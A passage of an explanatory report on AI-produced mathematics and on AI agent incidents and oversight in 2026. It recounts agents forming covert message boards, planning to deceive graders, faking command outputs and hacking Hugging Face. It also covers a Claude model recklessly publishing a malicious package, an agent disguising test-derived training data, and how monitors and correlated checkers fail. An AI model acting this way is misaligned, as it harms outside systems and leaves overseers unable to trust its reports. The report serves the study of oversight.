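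Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, rewrote the whole proof instead. On 25 November they posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the original and the compact edition, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both passed.

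At ten seconds a line, one person could now read the whole compact edition in about five weeks. An ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two, whereas the original took a powerful machine 21 hours. The rewrite also shows that most of the original's length had nothing to do with the theorem's difficulty.

Short code can still be unclear, though. The edition meant for human readers is four times as long as the compact one, partly because it includes explanations. Lean checks only the code, so a proof would still pass if a comment gave the wrong reason for a step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a case of this kind, reported in a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. They found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A reader could study the written proof closely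 and still not know why the Lean proof works.

### How far mathematicians have got

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, as of 22 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's summary that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

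The outline became clear quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts:

1. A hard estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout arbitrarily distant ranges of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, those sums would behave in a way that the limit rules out. So there is no such zero.
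3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Specialists understand the second and third parts well. The first part contains most of the new mathematics, and the written accounts do not fully prove it. Rubinstein used three companies' AI systems to produce a 265-page guide, which derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of these accounts still have to rely on Lean for the hardest step.

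Mathematicians began using the result before they had a full explanation of it. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalised as part of it. In *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, a researcher building on one of OpenAI's theorems chose to rely on its formal proof rather than its text. A research field can therefore keep progressing for some time on results that its members cannot explain, and an AI laboratory could too.

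Formal proof can also help people understand. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began before AI could do such work, Johan Commelin led a team that checked a proof by Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle".

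Machine checking also exposed flaws in a rival proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's code, which turned out to be correct, was far harder to read than the manuscript.

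### Proofs that people digested sooner

Other AI proofs from the same autumn took less time to understand. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain by reading less of its input than an ordinary computer would. The startup's system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported that month that the proof had passed Lean's checks and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

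In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster methods for two standard problems in computer science. The first is finding the shortest paths between all points in a network, and the second, 3SUM, is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified it and strengthened the results.

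Many researchers had believed that the number of steps needed to solve 3SUM must grow roughly as n², where n is the length of the list. The new method needs about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves around 1% of the steps, all else being equal. The practical gain is negligible, so most of the value lies in the ideas, which people can use only once they understand them.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean catches immediately. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), whose author is sceptical of the release, reports that another twelve papers were corrected and calls most of the 722 unreadable.

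Buzzard writes on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader might assume so. More than a month after the release, people had not yet run the full set of checks on many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

Some of the difficulty is avoidable. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a complaint that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, but one researcher asked Claude for a clearer version of one proof and got it. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has called AI's record as an explainer "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and rushes past the interesting ones. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs and less for finding them first.

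Mathematicians have advantages here that overseers of AI research lack. A proof stays correct, so what people learn about it in the first month is still useful ten years later. A famous theorem also attracts far more attention than ordinary research. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. One of thirty training changes that an agent tries overnight will not get that attention, and the model it was for may be obsolete in six months.

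In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) points to the further advantage of having at least a human author to ask. Alpöge had steered Claude for months and knew where the main idea came from. There may be no such person when an agent works overnight from a one-line request.

### What could be proved about a training change

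Developers also use Lean to verify software, so an AI company could ask its agents for formal proofs about their code. The agent in the first section, for example, recommended giving a model partial credit during training for programs that pass some of their checks. Only some claims about this change are exact enough to prove.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Passing more checks never lowers the reward | A proof about the reward code |
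| The reward doesn't depend on the model's chain of thought | A proof about all the code that leads to the reward |
| The new model solves 70 of the 100 test problems | Running the test |
| The model will tell customers when their checks are faulty | Nothing yet, because the claim has no exact statement |

The first claim is easy to prove, but it would also hold for broken code that gave every program a reward of zero. Someone has to notice this and add a second requirement, such as that a program that passes every check earns the full reward. As in mathematics, whoever reads the statement has to think about what it leaves out.

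The second claim would be more valuable. Write R(x, y, c) for the reward when a model receives task x, gives answer y and writes reasoning c. The company would want a proof that

R(x, y, c) = R(x, y, c′)

for every task, every answer and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′. Such a proof could have prevented the error that let some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning reach its grader. It would have to cover the code that separates the answer from the reasoning, though. If that code accidentally copied the reasoning into y, the equation would still be true and the grader would still read the reasoning. Even a complete proof would not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, since rewarding answers alone can change it indirectly.

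The last claim is the one customers care about. To state it exactly, someone would have to define a faulty check as one that disagrees with what the customer wanted, which the customer may never have written down. The company could choose a narrower property, such as "the agent never edits a test file", enforce it by denying the agent permission to change those files, and prove that the permission system works. But the agent could still write a program that recognises the tests and passes only those, leaving the customer with a program that doesn't work even though the proof is correct.

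Proofs about the model itself are much harder than proofs about the code around it. Even if the company had an exact statement to prove, the proof would have to deal with billions of numbers produced by a training process that does nothing to make them easy to reason about. Testing every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

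The company can test a sample instead. If the model reports the fault in all of 10,000 randomly chosen cases, the company can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about 0.03% of cases like those. Lean could check the mathematics behind that figure, but not whether customers' cases will resemble the test cases, or whether the model will behave the same way when its input does not look like a test.

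## Incidents, outside reviews and the 2026 training pause

A developer can only test how a model behaves in situations that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for this or noticed while it was happening. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which are unusually good evidence of how well people keep track of what a large group of agents is doing in practice.

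### How a test turned into an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the others and from the internet. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that its public products have so that it could measure the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the attackers ran a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

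Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that Artifactory, the service from which they all downloaded software, let them create folders that other agents could see. One agent put a request for help in a folder's name. About 1,200 agents later used these folders as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

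Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got the flag, so they could have handed in their flags and received full marks. Anyone trying to predict the attack would have had to know about the broken tasks, the shared folders and the agents' mistaken belief about the grader.

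Over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack took part in it. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

### What people at OpenAI knew

There were message boards before the one in July. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to ordinary training tasks in May, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives further dates.

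| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents had taken control of Artifactory | An alert led staff to the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
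| 4–6 July | Heavy use made Artifactory crash | Security staff found the break-in and closed the known routes, but their leaders did not grasp the importance of the board |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16–17 July | Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
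| 19–20 July | Agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later |

The investigation that uncovered the full incident came 68 days after the first note. For much of that time, staff could follow what the agents were doing but could not predict what it would lead to. In June, they could correctly say that agents were using Artifactory as a message board.

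OpenAI already had monitors reading the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding sessions, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested it after learning what had happened. An earlier warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the on-call team did not act on a warning in June.

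OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes. For the most serious ones, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters, so a response within an hour could have prevented most of the damage. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

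### Six days to investigate 1,300 agents

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 31 years of full-time work to finish them. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would cover about 0.2%. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of computing.

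These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first agent to summarise this did not make the deception clear. A second agent, asked to review the case, thought the summary might have overstated its seriousness, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

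GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They saw no sign of this but were not confident that they would have noticed. They still think a similar investigation could not have been done in the same time without AI help.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick, all apparently aimed at the automated grader rather than at people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may be compatible, because the trick changed a command's output and not the stored log afterwards, though anyone relying on such a log would still be wrong about what the agent had done.

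To check whether they were missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. This showed that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because many were incomplete. The investigators didn't receive most of the transcripts until their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in an earlier set of 285. The public's knowledge was also incomplete at first. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved.

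Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended them but don't know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later, and nobody knows how far it would have gone if the others had kept running.

The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. OpenAI searched old training records and found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during a run that contributed to the research model. It believes that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for partners even when they were supposed to work alone. The outside reviewers could not test this explanation because their remit did not cover training and OpenAI had closed off access to the model. The Decoder reports that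 METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

After the news from OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found some that the review had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

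All four incidents happened in hacking tests from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written. The change came mostly from experiments on the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed the package.

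Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet.

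Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless about possible harm and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide its actions. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it had represented internally.

These experiments were possible because Anthropic could still run the model, which METR could not do at OpenAI. But even with the model, the full records and its own staff, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. The better explanation took about six weeks, and by then Anthropic was testing two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The findings about one model helped Anthropic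 test the next, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

The case also shows a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

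### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that provided virtual computers for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

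A further restriction followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's rules now required Astra to run in more secure environments, which many projects were not yet ready to use. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI says offset about 85% of the fall.

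These percentages are enough to estimate the change in the total. If Astra-class models start with 100 units of computing power, they lose 59.2, and 85% of that is about 50. For a 17.2% increase to equal 50 units, the other models must have started with about 293.

| | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

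The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving their work to models they could still use, which fits what they told the company. Restricting one model to give people more time to understand AI therefore slows new results about that model, but the company still produces nearly as much overall. The restriction may still help if the other models are older and better understood, but OpenAI doesn't say which models these were.

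As an experiment, the episode is limited to one week at one company, with no comparison group. Astra's starting level was already unusual because most of the computing power it had used since 20 July went to testing the new safety and security measures. The figures also describe only chips, and OpenAI published no measure of what its staff learned in the extra time.

The two-week pause was short compared with the investigation. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published its findings four weeks later, without having studied how training produced the behaviour. Eight days after that, OpenAI released Astra, whose chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor's. To give people more time, a pause would have to last about as long as the studies it is meant to allow. The company would also have to limit its total computing power or reserve the chips freed by the pause for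 safety work.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. In August it said that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its September assessment acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

### What outsiders can see

On 20 October, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of such models causing a catastrophe was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

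A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities requires little understanding of what the model is trying to do, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and something else then has to replace it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

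The report disclosed several failures, including one, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that involved unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both companies have since given outsiders more regular access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

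This kind of access depends on the company's goodwill. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported this month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to say what the auditors will examine. California's law SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the catastrophic risks of using them internally and to report on those risks, with quarterly summaries.

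Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI searched companies' publications for the people responsible for these tasks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that they found no named person or team in charge of the quarterly summaries, or of pausing or restricting a model in internal use. They found one named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately. OpenAI has now said that its safety, security and research teams should pause an activity after a serious alert. The embedded assessors' published role is to examine and report, so the decision to stop remains with the company.

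A decision to stop can also take days to carry out. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July, it found another version still running.

### How much nobody noticed

Most of these incidents became known because the agents did something conspicuous, such as crashing a service, setting off a security alarm or breaking into a company that was watching for intruders. An agent that quietly misreports an experiment does none of these things, so case reports probably underrepresent such failures. Most of the reports also concern hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday research.

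Companies may also know of incidents that they haven't made public. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mentions another group of OpenAI agents that had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover, which became public only in early September.

Anthropic has made the most thorough search so far. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

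This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to show how well the search works. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, so the result gives 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about that share. Even that assumes the known incidents are typical. They are probably easier to find than any that remain, because Anthropic found all four by searching transcripts in similar ways.

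## The argument over letting AI do the understanding

Anthropic could search its transcripts so thoroughly only because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan had flagged. Many AI researchers hope to use AI to study AI systems in general. If agents can speed up building AI, they should also be able to speed up studying it, summarise their own work and supervise one another. Lermen agrees that people will need such help, but doubts that trustworthy help will arrive in time.

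### The case for an automated alignment researcher

The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes how OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted its automated researcher to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI still has this aim. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research, but considers automated alignment research more urgent.

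Leike led that team with Ilya Sutskever and now works at Anthropic. In January 2026 he made the case again in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay whose subtitle adds that it "increasingly looks solvable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.
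2. They can check such a model's work, because it would work at about their own level and in their own field.
3. If people are capable of working out how to align a superintelligence, a model as good as they are can do so too.
4. Present methods work well on present models. Anthropic's main measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Its models improved greatly on this measure during 2025, often after simple changes to their training.
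5. Models improve in small steps, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way.

The second premise matters most for human understanding, and Leike expects it to fail eventually. He writes that once people no longer understand what models do, developers would be improving them against a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls that problem unsolved and hopes automated researchers will solve it while people can still follow their work.

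The fourth premise looks weaker than it did in January. Leike reported that one kind of serious misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Six months later, the company learned that Claude models had attacked real organisations, though it had found nothing as severe in its checks before release.

### Why capabilities may pull ahead

Lermen's first objection is that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best model solved about 20% of the problems in 2024, and several models solved more than 85% by early 2026. A model can't fake a working repair, but a dishonest model that recognises an honesty test will give the same answers as an honest one.

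Some goals of alignment research have no agreed definition. Researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means willing to let people correct them or shut them down. But they have not settled how such a system should act when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

Even if agents make alignment research much faster, people could end up worse off if capability research speeds up more. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away and the methods for controlling it are five years away, so people would be ready a year early. If agents make capability research ten times as fast and alignment research five times as fast, the capability arrives in about seven months, but the methods take a year.

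The size of the difference depends on the kind of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some of it only has to raise a number. Much of it is ordinary science, which people judge by experiments and mathematics. The rest is conceptual, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy.

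Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle group. For example, researchers can run experiments to test whether punishing a model for writing down bad intentions stops the bad behaviour or only hides it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such work, because people have a good record of judging science. He is more worried about conceptual questions, such as which dangers to prepare for and whether a safety argument holds together.

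### Ten failures that agents could score

The main reply to the asymmetry objection is that researchers can turn many alignment problems into scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small model. Each training run took about 30 minutes.

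The agents saw their scores on three to five tests per problem. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

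For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of the tests mattered, because when agents had only one test to improve on, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had made proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The safety researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

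Lermen's claim that alignment research mostly lacks good scores is therefore too strong for known, common failures. But people had to know about each failure and build tests for it before the agents could start. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days. If every attempt needed a three-day trial, five agents would take 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

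Companies also have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems. An agent that flatters its user or cheats on tests is also bad at capability research, so Carlsmith expects developers to work hard on judging AI output in general. But he points out that a company can try again after a failed training run, while it may not be able to after relying on a flawed safety argument. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

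### Who checks the overseer

Lermen's second objection is that the reply is circular. People would rely on an AI overseer because they can't check the research themselves, but a reliable overseer is one of the things the research is supposed to produce.

Carlsmith denies that this is a vicious circle. People could build an AI that does conceptual alignment research without first doing most of that research themselves, just as they could build an AI physicist without first making its discoveries. They would start with agents that do experimental work, which people can judge, and use those agents to learn which oversight methods succeed.

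In one experiment he suggests, developers would keep a recent scientific result out of a model's training data and ask people from outside that field to reach the result with the model's help. Because the developers already know the answer, they could measure how often the oversight method leads people astray. They could also train a model on easy problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones that people can still check. This would give some evidence about whether it stays reliable on problems that people can't check.

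Another way to avoid this circularity is to use an overseer that is weaker than the system it oversees but better tested. Developers may have months of experience with an older model, and it may be too limited to carry out a complicated deception. Chen and colleagues tried something similar when they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the finished model's 72%.

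This shows that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The audit that measured the success was also the one Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. In Engels and colleagues' games, oversight often failed across large capability gaps, which is a reason not to expect the same result from a much weaker overseer.

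In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find a problem even with small steps. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents assesses whether the next is safe. In most sciences, a wrong idea eventually fails an experiment and researchers correct it. But if the agents wrongly judge their successor to be safe, people may find out only after deploying a dangerous system.

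### When checkers share their mistakes

Proponents could answer that no single overseer has to be reliable. If several AI systems check the same work and make different mistakes, one will usually catch a fault that another misses. Leike similarly suggests asking models to replicate important results many times. This helps less the more often the checkers make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. They calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

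n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two different styles of prompt. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Leading models from three different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4. Adding more judges like them would never raise the figure above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

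A similar study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that all nine of its AI judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

To see what this means for oversight, imagine 1,000 bad changes to a company's code and a first checker that misses 10% of them. If the second checker misses a share p₂ and the first a share p₁, the share that both miss is

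p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this formula to different second checkers, using correlations from Hossain and colleagues' study. The last row uses the small models' error rate and their much lower correlation with the leading models.

| Second checker | Share it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Bad changes that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Equally good, with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 10 |
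| Equally good, from another leading company | 10% | 0.56 | 60 |
| Much weaker, with different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 44 |

The second leading model catches 40 of the 100 missed changes, whereas the company would have expected it to catch 90 if the models' mistakes were independent. A much weaker model catches slightly more because it makes different mistakes, but it would also raise many more false alarms. These correlations come from tests in which models chose between two answers, so they could be higher or lower for code review.

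In practice, this means choosing checkers for how differently they fail as well as for how reliable they are. But a low measured correlation between their votes doesn't prove that they are independent. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by only some of the judges, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even though the majority vote became less reliable.

Shared errors can also undermine a body of research in which every paper is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, all indicating that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the odds of scheming start even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless,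 the chance of scheming is about 5%. A hundred more papers built on that theory would still leave it at about 5%.

Agents tend to choose similar approaches. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field run by one model or a few closely related ones would lose this protection.

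### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to trust a piece of research. People can examine the work itself or the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate could work through its claims, or find out who wrote it and how experts reviewed it.

People usually combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this assumes the suspect couldn't have invented such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

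One incident in Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why overseers need both. The rules banned agents from using the tests in any form to make training data. An agent working on sycophancy still planned examples that followed the pattern of one test. It expected a reviewer to object, and wrote in its reasoning, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

An overseer who examined only the work would read the agent's description of its method, inspect the code and look at the scores. The description might be accurate but incomplete, and the code might match it. The best evidence would be the hidden test, because a model that had only learned the pattern of the known tests should improve less on it. An overseer who examined the process would read the agent's reasoning and find the plan to disguise the data. That would give them reason to be more suspicious of the agent's other descriptions,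 even those that looked fine.

Chen and colleagues did both. Their monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck, and none of the 39 became a method that the team reported. But monitoring an agent's reasoning works only while the agent writes its plans down, and GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that agents may write down less in future. People would then have to rely more on the work itself, which is also becoming harder for them to judge.

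### A mistaken AI and a misleading one

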